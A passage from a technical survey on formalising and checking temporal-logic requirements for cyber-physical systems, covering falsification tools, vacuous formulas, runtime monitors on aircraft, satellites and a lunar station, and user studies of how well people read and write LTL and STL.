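The tool Part-X also estimates what share of all inputs would violate a requirement. For the first-gear rule, with a throttle that moved smoothly between set points, it found no violation and put the upper limit on that share at zero, with 95% confidence. Another tool, ATheNA, found a violation in five of ten trials under the same competition rules, which let each team shape its own inputs. When the throttle could jump from one value to another, Part-X found a violation in every trial, after about 13 simulations on average. Its estimate of zero covered only the inputs it was allowed to try, so someone who knows how drivers use the pedals has to specify which inputs to include.

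### A gear change that never happens

A run also satisfies the first-gear rule if the gearbox never shifts into first gear. This is vacuous satisfaction, as when a drive with no obstacle satisfies the stopping requirement. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) reports 2,000 runs of the transmission model. In 1,994 of them the gearbox never shifted into first gear, so those runs give no evidence about how long it stays there.

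The car starts at rest, and if it only speeds up, it would not normally return to first gear. ATheNA's developers studied the model and steered their tool towards a throttle opened to 35%, closed, and reopened to 50%, with heavy braking. Robustness gives a search little help in finding such a sequence because the gear changes only when the shift happens, so the robustness value hardly reflects how close a run came to shifting. Hoxha and colleagues had warned that requirements about gears would be harder to test.

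Dokhanchi and colleagues detect vacuous runs by checking each run against a second formula, which is true if the trigger never occurs. They flag every run that satisfies this formula, so engineers can discard those runs or look for inputs that make the trigger occur.

The six remaining runs have a different problem. STL treats time as continuous, so it has no "next" moment, and the team replaced X with "within 0.04 seconds". Their printed formula is

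G[0,27.5]((¬gear1 ∧ F(0,0.04] gear1) → G[0,2.5] gear1)

The last window now has a square bracket before the 0, so it includes the present moment. When the trigger is true, the car is not yet in first gear, but the response requires it to be. Any run in which the car enters first gear therefore violates the formula, even if the car then stays there for a minute. The competition's version avoids this by letting the 2.5 seconds start up to a tenth of a second after the trigger.

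Toyota's settling requirement carries a similar risk. A "rise" means that the throttle goes from 8.8 degrees to a new value within a short interval, 0.02 seconds in the tests. In the model, the throttle plate lags behind the driver's command and covers only about 18% of the distance in that time. The benchmark's text describes the command, but the printed formula uses the symbol for the plate. If an engineer applies the formula to the plate, the requirement passes vacuously because "rise" is never true.

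### Thirty people and a drawing tool

*ViSpec* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) introduced a graphical tool for people without training in logic. The user draws when a signal should be above or below a threshold and how one event depends on another, and the tool produces the STL formula. It can express only some STL formulas, including common kinds such as "always", "eventually" and "if this happens, then that follows".

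Thirty people tried it in a user study. Twenty came from Arizona State University, mostly with engineering backgrounds, and had little or no experience with requirements. The other ten worked in industry near Phoenix and had experience with requirements, though not necessarily with logic. Each had to turn ten English sentences about a car's speed and engine speed into formulas. Dokhanchi and colleagues later ran automatic checks on 87 of the formulas. In the examples below, "fast" means a speed above 100.

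| English | Formula from a participant's drawing | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 seconds, speed goes over 100 and stays above it for 20 seconds | F[0,30](fast → G[0,20] fast) | Always true |
| The same sentence | F[0,30] fast ∧ F[0,20] fast | First half redundant |
| At every moment in the first 40 seconds, speed goes over 100 within the next 10 | G[0,40] fast ∧ G[0,40] F[0,10] fast | Second half redundant |

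Every car satisfies the first formula. If its speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the implication is true. If its speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start. Replacing the arrow with ∧ gives the intended meaning.

Drawing was not the cause of this mistake. Fainekos (2015), in *MTL usage survey*, invited people who knew temporal logic to formalise requirements directly, partly to compare them with untrained VISPEC users. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote the same always-true formula. The paper that reports this has the same slip in one of its own transmission formulas, where an arrow replaces the ∧ of the original benchmark:

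F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] engine ≤ 4500)

The car starts at rest, so the "if" part is false at the first moment and every run satisfies the formula.

### What the automatic checks catch

The checks run before any simulation and need only the formula. They use a solver, a program that decides whether any trace could satisfy a formula.

1. Validity: if no trace satisfies the formula, it is never true. If no trace satisfies its negation, it is always true.
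2. Redundancy: the program removes one part of an "and" and tests whether the remaining parts already guarantee it.
3. Vacuity: the program replaces one atomic proposition with "false". If the original formula guarantees the altered one, that proposition made no difference.

A speed above 100 is also above 80, but a solver that treats "speed > 100" and "speed > 80" as unrelated propositions will miss the redundancy between them. The team therefore splits speeds into ranges that don't overlap, such as "80 to 100" and "above 100".

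Of the 87 formulas, 5 failed the validity check, 9 the redundancy check and 5 the vacuity check, or 22% in all. One vacuity check took 11 hours. The other 68 formulas passed, but a formula can pass all three checks and still be wrong. For example, deleting the redundant half of the second formula in the table leaves F[0,20] fast, which passes but doesn't require the car to stay above 100.

The vacuity check would flag the faulty first-gear formula, because replacing its response with "false" changes nothing. None of the checks would flag the formula about 80 mph and 4,500 rpm. A car that starts at 90 mph could violate it, and the solver can't rule out that case without a constraint that the car starts at rest.

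### Units, tolerances and gaps between readings

Calculating robustness can mean comparing numbers with different units. One transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 mph for the first 4. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,200 rpm in two runs, and in the first 4 seconds the car reaches 33 mph in one and 36 mph in the other. Both runs have a robustness of 200, because the engine passes its threshold by 200 rpm and 200 is larger than either speed margin.

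| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine too fast for the rule to apply, by | 200 rpm | 200 rpm |
| Margin below 35 mph | 2 | −1 |
| Robustness (the larger number) | 200 | 200 |

Run 2 is closer to a violation because only the engine speed still has to change, but both runs score 200, so the search ranks them equally. Dividing each signal by its usual range helps. ForeSee does not compare values from different signals.

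A simpler mistake is to mix up a signal's units. The Toyota model takes engine speed in radians per second, but its requirements give the range as 900 to 1,100 rpm. An engineer who enters 1,000 without converting it simulates an engine running at about 9,500 rpm.

Whether a tool finds a violation can depend on the tolerance in the requirement. S-TaLiRo found no violation of the settling requirement at 2%, but six tools found violations at the 0.8% used in the competition. The Toyota benchmark allows for errors of up to 5% in the airflow sensor and fuel injector and 1% in the oxygen sensor. The controller relies on the oxygen sensor, so if the sensor reads 1% high, the true ratio settles about 1% too low. A car with this error can meet the 2% tolerance but not the 0.8% one. Jin and colleagues describe their requirements as illustrations, not as limits for real engines, so whoever adapts them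 has to find out how accurate the sensors are. Robustness helps here, because a run that passes by 3 mph still passes if the speedometer is wrong by 2 mph. The transmission model has no noise, though Hoxha and colleagues suggested adding it.

Simulators record a signal at separate moments, and a violation can fall between them. In the speed trace above, the speed could have dipped briefly below 100 between the readings of 103, 108 and 105. Ten readings a second would rule this out, because even a car braking at 9 metres per second squared loses only about 2 mph in a tenth of a second, less than the margin of 3. An engineer can therefore choose the sampling rate from the margin and how fast the signal can change. The Python tool PSY-TaLiRo offers one monitor for separate readings and another for continuous time. Both use RTAMT, a library for calculating robustness (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković,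 2025, *RTAMT*).

The competition organisers recheck many of the reported violations with a separate program, though it doesn't yet support every model. These checks exposed two kinds of error. The tool FalCAuN treats signals as separate readings, and some of its violations disappeared when the signals were treated as continuous. In the fuel-control problem, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. Some tools used values just under the limit that were rounded to exactly 61.2 on export, so the checker rejected them as illegal inputs.

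### Templates for control engineers

Control engineers describe signals by their shape, such as how far a value overshoots its target and how soon it settles. *ST-Lib* (Kapinski, Jin and colleagues, 2016) is a library of STL templates for such shapes, with numbers to fill in. Engineers can use a template to sort simulation runs by whether they show the shape, or to search for the worst value a given model produces. If the worst overshoot found is 4%, an engineer can judge that figure without reading a formula, though a longer search might find a worse one. The evidence for the library's usefulness is two case studies.

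Engineers at Volvo Cars can generate STL formulas from requirements drawn as Simulink diagrams, a notation they already use. Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues (2020) published seven such requirements, with 17 STL formulas generated from them, in *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They disguised the original requirements by rewriting them for the automatic transmission model. They wanted to give testing tools formulas as large and complicated as industrial ones, which the hand-written benchmarks lack.

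## Requirements checked during flight

Simulator tests cover only the inputs that engineers or their tools select. During flight, a runtime monitor can evaluate the same formulas on what actually happens. Monitors are most useful when engineers cannot prove a machine correct beforehand, either because a part of it learned its behaviour from data or because the whole machine is too complicated.

### Why engineers monitor what they cannot prove

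A proof needs a model and a precise requirement. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images lacks a precise requirement, since nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Even with a precise requirement, the tools may fail to reach an answer, as Kind 2 did on Lockheed Martin's neural network. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, write that the traditional ways of assuring flight software don't work for machine learning or off-the-shelf parts. A proof also covers only the surroundings described in the model, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that engineers cannot fully anticipate the system's surroundings before it is in use.

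A monitor evaluates a formula on one trace, the current flight. This takes much less computation than searching all possible traces, but the result covers only that flight.

A monitor depends on the source of its variables. Suppose the monitor for the stopping requirement, G(obstacle → F[0,2] stopped), takes "obstacle" from the car's pedestrian-detection network. If the network misses a pedestrian, "obstacle" stays false, so the formula is vacuously satisfied and the car drives on. The monitor would catch slow braking but not the missed detection, which is the failure that made people want a monitor. A separate source such as radar would help, although radar can also respond to harmless objects like a metal sign.

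### From a FRETish sentence to code in C

Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, connected FRET to code that can run on an aircraft. Their example is meant to prevent a stall, a sudden loss of lift. If the airspeed is below 100 metres per second in flight, the autopilot must bring it back to at least 100 within ten seconds. With "slow" for an airspeed below 100, the steps are:

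1. An engineer writes "in flight mode if slow the aircraft shall within 10 seconds satisfy !slow".
2. FRET produces a formula about the past.
3. The engineer tells FRET where each variable comes from. Here "flight" means that the altitude is above zero.
4. Ogma, a NASA tool, translates the formula into Copilot, a monitoring language in which each variable is a stream with one value per time step.
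5. Copilot's compiler produces the C code.

The full formula runs to several lines, but with one reading per second its core is

O[10,10] became_slow → O[0,9] (¬slow ∨ flight_began)

If the airspeed fell below 100 exactly ten seconds ago, it must have returned to 100 or more since then, unless a new flight has begun.

The C code contains a function, "step", which the aircraft's software calls after copying the latest sensor readings into the monitor's variables. If the requirement is broken, "step" calls a handler, a function the engineer writes to respond to the violation. The generated code has no loops and never allocates extra memory, so its running time and memory use are predictable.

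Perez and colleagues tested the monitor in the X-Plane flight simulator by stalling an aircraft. The alarm came on after ten seconds below the threshold, because the formula isn't violated until the deadline passes. It stayed on after the aircraft recovered, because the complete formula covers the whole flight so far and one violation keeps it false. That suits an investigator reading a log, but a pilot who has recovered from one stall gets no new warning of the next.

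The formula would also cause alarms on normal flights, because airliners land well below 100 metres per second, a figure Perez and colleagues chose only as an illustration. Even the A320 at Warsaw, which came in faster than usual, touched down at about 87 metres per second over the ground. The definition of "flight" can also cause false alarms. If the altimeter gives height above sea level, an aircraft parked in Denver counts as "in flight" at zero airspeed, and the alarm comes on ten seconds after the monitor starts.

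The team also attached monitors to C code for two of Lockheed Martin's ten problems and fed the code random inputs. The results agreed with those from model checking, and some came within seconds where model checkers had timed out.

A bug in Copilot's compiler could introduce errors into every monitor it produces, so Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the C code and the Copilot program give the same outputs for the same inputs. The tool found several bugs in Copilot, which developers have since fixed. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof doesn't cover the handlers, and it assumes that they don't modify the monitor's memory.

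NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they occurred. The engineers also tested that the monitors stayed within time and memory limits and did not crash, because a faulty monitor could endanger the drone.

Requirements can change from one flight to the next. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), about NASA's ICAROUS software for unmanned aircraft, describes generating new monitors for each flight and installing them before take-off. That leaves less time to review each formula.

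### Two seconds of "not yet known"

The GPS rule concerns only the present moment, so a monitor can evaluate it immediately. A rule with a deadline takes longer to evaluate. In the table, an obstacle appears at second 1 and the vehicle stops at second 4, one second after the deadline.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stopped | no | no | no | no | yes |
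| Future-time verdict for second 1 | | not yet known | not yet known | false | false |
| Future-time verdict for second 2 | | | not yet known | not yet known | true |
| Past-time formula | true | true | true | false | true |

The future-time formula is obstacle → F[0,2] stopped. Its verdict is unknown until the vehicle stops or the deadline passes, so a stop at second 2 would have given a verdict before the deadline.

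The past-time formula, O[2,2] obstacle → O[0,2] stopped, also becomes false at second 3. It is true at seconds 1 and 2 because it checks for an obstacle two seconds earlier, when there was none. If a dashboard light were green when this formula was true and red when it was false, the driver would see green while the car approached the obstacle, red for one second, and then green again.

R2U2, a monitor developed by Iowa State University and NASA's Ames Research Center, avoids this confusion by labelling each verdict with the time it applies to. At second 4, it would report "true" for second 2.

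A "not yet known" verdict gives a driver or controller no guidance on what to do. If the car brakes whenever the verdict is "not yet known", it brakes for every obstacle, and the monitor is effectively controlling the car. If it waits for a definite verdict, the monitor reports the violation only at second 3, when the car should already have stopped. Engineers can shorten the wait by adding a requirement about an earlier step, such as G(obstacle → F[0,0.5] braking), which gives a verdict within half a second.

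Monitors can also predict violations. *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, by Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, describes monitors that project the current state forward and evaluate the formula on the result. A car travelling at 12 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 1.5 seconds to stop. If it hasn't started braking half a second after the obstacle appears, it will miss the two-second deadline, and a predictive monitor can report this 1.5 seconds before the past-time formula is violated. The prediction depends on the braking rate. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 2.4 seconds to stop, so it can't meet the deadline even if it brakes immediately. A monitor that assumed 8 would still wait half a second before reporting the violation.

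### Twenty-two formulas for a small satellite

Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, put the R2U2 monitor on the main computer of a satellite built by students at Iowa State University. They wrote 22 formulas for the satellite's electrical power system from the manufacturer's manuals and the mission's operating plan. They were experts on R2U2, which Rozier helped develop, but had not designed the power system.

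One formula came from a rule of the International Space Station, from which the satellite was due to launch. The rule allows only the power system and the main computer to be on for the first thirty minutes. The monitor takes a reading every five seconds, so the team wrote G[0,360] followed by a list of everything that must be off. The interval includes both ends, so it covers 361 readings, the last at exactly thirty minutes. If the radio comes on at thirty minutes, as the rule allows, the last reading could count as a violation.

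The version on the satellite left out the time limit. R2U2 evaluates each formula afresh at every reading, so the team had the main computer ignore this formula's verdicts after half an hour. From then on, normal use of the radio violates the formula at every reading, up to 17,280 times a day. Ordinary code therefore handles the time limit, and a mistake in that code could make the satellite treat normal operation as a fault.

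The team tested the system on the ground by using the manufacturer's software to switch power lines and subsystems on and off at the wrong times. The satellite recovered from all eight kinds of fault. The monitor also exposed a possible error in how the manufacturer's firmware detects low voltage, and the manufacturer investigated. The team described no comparable error in its own formulas, but the tests were a limited check on them because the people who wrote the formulas also chose the faults.

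### Contracts for a space station without a crew

NASA designed Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit, to operate for long periods with no crew and only intermittent contact with Earth. Software called the Vehicle System Manager coordinates the station's modules. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger's team specified this software with assume-guarantee contracts, which they derived from the station's main use cases. Each contract states an assumption about the circumstances and a guarantee that must hold when the assumption does.

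In *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier adapted R2U2 for the project. Their example contract requires exactly one of three tasks to be using a shared resource whenever that resource is active.

| Moment | Resource active | Tasks using it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | A | true |
| 1 | yes | B | true |
| 2 | no | none | inactive |
| 3 | yes | A and B | false |

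An ordinary "if … then" formula would be true at moment 2. The verdict "inactive" marks the formula as vacuously satisfied, so nobody counts it as evidence that the tasks share the resource correctly. "Inactive" is final, unlike "not yet known".

In R2U2's older notation, this contract took three formulas over variables named a0 to a3, and a reader had to remember that a2 meant task B. The new notation needs only one formula and uses the engineers' own names, so they can more easily check that the formula matches what they meant.

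Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) also use the contracts before flight. Controllers on Earth prepare the station's task timelines. A program simulates each timeline many times with random delays and failures, and R2U2 checks the results against contracts that another program generates. A realistic timeline produces thousands of verdicts per run, so the team built tools to trace each failed verdict to the task that caused it. They found generating the contracts straightforward, but don't report how many there were or how many mistakes were found in them. If the generator and the timeline use the same database, a wrong entry could affect both, and the check would pass.

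The contracts have not yet been used in a real flight. Gateway was still only planned in spring 2026, when its manufacturer and NASA's administrator were disputing how much its modules had corroded, as Starlust's *NASA's Lunar Gateway controversy grows as module manufacturer downplays Isaacman's corrosion claims* (2026) reports.

### After the alarm

Ogma generates the monitor, but according to the documentation of Space ROS, a version of the Robot Operating System for spacecraft, users decide how to respond to a violation. The response might be to write to a log, warn a pilot or, as on the Iowa State satellite, start a prepared recovery procedure. *GURU* (2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft until it nears the edge of its safe range, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. The switch has to happen while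 the simpler controller can still recover, so the switching limit must lie inside the true edge. A wider margin gives more time to recover but causes more unnecessary switches.

Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger give an example of a limit that was too cautious. During a SpaceX launch in November 2020, three temperature sensors on propellant heaters showed values out of range. Engineers found that the heaters were working and the limit was wrong, and arranged a workaround. The false alarm did little harm because people were available to investigate. On an empty station out of contact with Earth, software would have to respond, and might switch off a working heater.

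Even a monitor with a very low error rate can raise false alarms regularly. If a car's monitor evaluates a formula ten times a second and is wrong once in a million evaluations, it produces a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. If the response is an emergency stop, the car brakes hard unnecessarily each time, possibly on a motorway.

Filtering sensor readings can reduce the effect of noise, but the filter needs checking too. Scott and colleagues illustrate Copilot with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heat on below 18°C. If four readings are 19.5°C and a faulty sensor then gives −50°C, the lowest value it can report, the average is 5.6°C and the heat comes on. Requiring five low readings in a row would keep the bad one from turning on the heat, but in a cold room the heat would come on four steps after the first low reading.

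A monitor raises no alarm if its formula is too weak to rule out a failure. For example, a monitor built from the Mars Polar Lander's software document could have missed the early engine shutdown, even if CopilotVerifier had proved the monitor's code correct.

Iowa State's Nova Somnium rocket crashed in 2019 after its airbrakes opened while the motor was still burning. In *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021) ran the runtime monitor R2U2 on the recorded flight data and concluded that it would have prevented the accident. This test is good evidence that the monitor can detect the fault in time, but weaker evidence that the team would have written the right formula before the launch, since they already knew what had gone wrong. The recording also cannot show how the rocket would have flown after the monitor intervened.

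## Experiments on whether people can read temporal logic

A runtime monitor enforces whatever formula somebody approved. In every case so far, a person has had to judge whether a formula, or a sentence standing for one, was right. Since 2020, researchers at Brown University and at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, have tested how well people do this. The formulas were short and the systems were simple, such as a panel with three lights. Participants, some of whom were researchers who already knew temporal logic, still made many mistakes.

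### Does this rule guarantee a win?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it brings a flag home while avoiding the red robots, which never move. Each question showed a starting position and a rule in signal temporal logic that limited what the blue robots could do. Participants decided whether every plan that obeys the rule wins, some plan obeys it and loses, or no plan can obey it.

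For example, a rule might require a blue robot to reach the flag within ten steps and to keep away from red robots during those steps. This rule allows a loss, because the robot could obey it for ten steps and then walk into a red one, even though it is easy to picture a robot that obeys the rule and wins. Participants had to consider every possible run, as a model checker does, which is harder than judging a single run.

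On average they answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would get 33%. But half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

Most of the participants' answers were right when a rule guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. With a real machine, missing a possible loss is the dangerous error, because the reviewer approves a rule that permits an accident.

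Each rule appeared in one of three formats: a raw formula, English text with one condition per line, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. But the text translated the operators literally, so the result doesn't show whether FRET's explanations and timelines would help. The length of the rule, from 17 to 49 symbols, also made no significant difference to accuracy.

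People who knew formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The group was small, and specialists usually leave this kind of checking to a program. Still, the result suggests that a team should not treat a specialist's confidence in a formula as evidence that it is right.

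Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

### Drawing a run before answering

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge rules better if they first have to work out examples. The study used a simpler game, in which a blue robot must reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The 55 participants each judged ten rules, choosing only between "valid" and "invalid".

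One group simply judged whether a rule was valid. Two other groups first had to draw runs on the grid, either three that obeyed the rule and won, to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost, to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, a runtime monitor rejected any run that broke the rule.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
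| Draw runs, checked by a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall figure was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. With fewer than twenty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but it does rule out a very large one.

The drawings help to explain why. In the unchecked group, 34% of the runs broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But when a rule allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but their winning runs seem to have convinced them to approve it. Asking for three wins may have encouraged this mistake. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and ask whether the rule could stop it. A model checker works much the same way when it searches for a trace that the requirement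 forbids.

The rise from 45% to 65% does not show that people had improved, because the 2024 experiment had two possible answers instead of three, which raises the expected score for random guessing from 33% to 50%. If every participant either knew the answer or guessed evenly, the scores would mean that people knew about 18% of the answers in the 2023 experiment and 30% in the 2024 one. Even that comparison is doubtful, since people in the 2023 experiment did not guess evenly. The games were also different, the 2024 rules were longer (43 to 97 symbols), and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up.

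### Lights on a panel

The Lincoln Laboratory task requires both understanding a formula and reasoning about everything it permits. *Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues at Brown (2022), concentrates on understanding. The work began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic at a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed.

The researchers ran four rounds of questions. In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions for one another, and the researchers used the results to choose questions for later rounds. Most of the later questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula.

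| Participants | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students explaining their reasoning aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. That is bad news for formalisation, which consists of writing them.

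The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was to leave out "always". In English, "when the red light is on, the green light is on" normally means every time, without saying so, but in LTL, red → green concerns only the first moment of the trace. If an engineer wrote the stopping requirement as obstacle → F[0,2] stopped, any drive that began on a clear road would satisfy it, whatever the vehicle did later. FRET avoids this mistake by adding the outer "always" automatically.

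Participants had the most trouble reading "until". About half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought that "p until q" could be true even if q never happens. That is the meaning of "weak until", the operator needed for the requirement to stay stopped until the obstacle has gone. Other participants thought that p must become false when q becomes true, but LTL allows p to stay true.

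Some of the disagreement came from the English wording. For "Blue will turn on", the researchers expected F blue, meaning that the light is on now or later. Eighteen answers in 2021 fitted another reading, most often that the light must be off now and come on later. Greenman and colleagues classed these answers as reasonable and reworded the questions for the next round. The expected reading treats "turn on" as a holding condition, while the most common alternative treats it as a trigger condition.

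English keywords also caused mistakes. In 2021 the students used a language in which "after" was the "next" operator. Some wrote "red after not red", using "after" to join two events as in English. The tool accepted this because it treated a space between two terms as "and", so it checked a formula the students had not intended. The Brown team renamed the operator "next_state", and the board that oversees Alloy, the modelling tool the language is built on, agreed that only a line break should count as "and".

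All the students had the same instructor at one university, and none of the participants was working on a real system. The researchers also looked mainly at wrong answers, but people can write a correct formula despite a misunderstanding. For example, someone might add "and eventually q" to "p until q" because they think "until" doesn't require q to happen.

### Exactly one dose

One of the questions asked for a formula saying that the red light is on in exactly one state. Suppose the same sentence concerns a hospital robot that must give a patient exactly one dose of a drug. A correct formula and a common wrong answer are:

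Correct: ¬dose U (dose ∧ X G ¬dose)

Wrong: F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose)

The wrong formula sounds reasonable when read in English as "eventually there is a dose, and from the next moment on there is never another." People who write it seem to think that "eventually" refers to the first dose. But any suitable moment satisfies "eventually", including the last of several doses, so the formula holds in this trace, where the robot gives two doses and then stops for good.

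| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose given | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dose now and none later | no | no | no | yes | no |
| No dose before now | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The wrong formula is true if the third row has at least one "yes", and it has one at moment 4. The correct formula is false for this trace because it requires a "yes" in both of the last two rows at the same moment, which never happens. A robot could give fifty doses and still satisfy the wrong formula, as long as it eventually stopped.

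Twelve students made this mistake in 2021 and three in 2022, and four of the researchers' answers contained it. Greenman and colleagues had also seen it in a robotics paper and in research talks. A reviewer who saw the two-dose trace would reject the formula at once, but none of the standard automatic checks would flag it, because some traces satisfy it, others don't, and every part of it matters.

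### Traces that come to an end

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the surveys to the version of the logic for traces that end, which suits recordings of real machines. They collected over 3,000 answers in five surveys of students in Britain and the United States and researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logic.

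| Participants | Wrong when judging a trace | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 British students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people, mostly symposium researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 American students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 American students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

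The groups answered different questions under different conditions, so the rows are not a ranking. The researchers had fifteen minutes during a conference, while the students did theirs as homework. Comparisons within a row are more reliable, and in every row judging a trace was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. This supports showing people traces when they review a requirement. But most of the trace questions had yes-or-no answers, so a person who understood nothing would get about half of them right, which makes the American students' 27% worse than it looks.

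Finite traces create mistakes of their own, because "next" requires a next moment to exist. Participants had to describe this formula:

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

Under the formula, whenever the red light is on, it must be off at the next moment and on again at the moment after that. Because this applies every time the light is on, no finite trace with a red light in it can satisfy the formula. Seven answers left this out and described the formula as an ordinary rule about blinking. A monitor that used it would report a violation in every recording of a correctly blinking light. To avoid this, logicians use a "weak next" operator, which is true if the trace has ended.

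The correct formula for the single dose has the same problem. If the robot gives its only dose at the last reading of the recording, X refers to a moment that doesn't exist, so the formula is false.

The British students of 2023 are the best evidence that motivated people can learn to avoid these mistakes. They had earlier taken the Brown survey on ordinary LTL after one lecture, and 92% of their answers were correct. However, they had chosen an advanced course on programs that plan their own behaviour using temporal logic, so they were probably keener and better prepared than most engineers.

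### A tutor built from the mistakes

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, used the list of mistakes to build a free website, the LTL Tutor. One of its multiple-choice questions asks for a formula requiring that whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later, which is G(engine → F headlight). The site generates the wrong options by introducing typical mistakes into the correct formula. Dropping the "always" gives engine → F headlight, and dropping the "eventually" gives G(engine → headlight).

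A learner who picks a wrong option sees a trace, similar to the table of doses above, that satisfies either that option or the right formula but not both. After five wrong answers, the program explains the misunderstanding that best accounts for them. It also generates more questions on the operators that the learner gets wrong.

By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common mistake was again forgetting "always", which accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. These shares depend partly on which wrong options the program offers, and it can't detect a misunderstanding that isn't on its list. Prasad and colleagues describe how the tutor works and who has used it, but report no experiment on whether its users write better formulas afterwards. *Eventually, Understanding*, a March 2026 talk about the tutor by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, still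 used the two readings of "x until y" as an example of what learners get wrong.

The English side of such questions is hard to get right too. In slides that share the 2025 paper's title, Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025) pair the sentence "The blue light turns on exactly once" with the formula

¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue)

This formula allows the light to be on for only one moment. It excludes a light that comes on once and stays on for an hour, even though that light also "turns on exactly once". The slide is meant as a warning about a mistake in logic, but its English sentence fits two different requirements.

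### Other notations and ready-made patterns

People have done better with some other notations. Siu and colleagues describe experiments on Z, a notation that specifies programs with set theory. Students who were taking a course on specification identified its symbols correctly 89% of the time, handled logical implications correctly 79% of the time, and were correct 63% of the time on incomplete descriptions of operations. That last task required them to work out what a specification leaves open, which is closer to what a reviewer of requirements has to do than recognising symbols.

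The largest experiment, *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), tested writing by having 215 computer science students in Vienna formalise business rules. It compared the catalogue of patterns by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett with raw LTL and with a query language for streams of events. The rules written with patterns were more correct overall, though the more advanced students did about as well with the event language.

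An example that Czepa and colleagues use to explain correctness suggests why patterns help. The rule is that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened, and they give this formula as correct:

¬activity2 U activity1

This formula has the same flaw as the roboticists' "past avoidance" template, because it is false if neither activity ever happens. The pattern for this rule in Dwyer's catalogue uses "weak until", so a student who picks it avoids the mistake without knowing about it. The example doesn't show how the researchers marked the students' answers.

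People who use patterns still have to interpret the English, as the disagreements between two writers of the robotics catalogue showed. So do people who draw their requirements, as the always-true formulas from ViSpec users showed.

### From a grid game to an engineer's own system

The volunteers in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments were new to the game, and most were new to formal methods. In 2023 they earned 67 cents for each right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. A control engineer reviewing her own autopilot has years of knowledge and much more at stake, so Siu and colleagues don't use their percentages to predict results on real projects.

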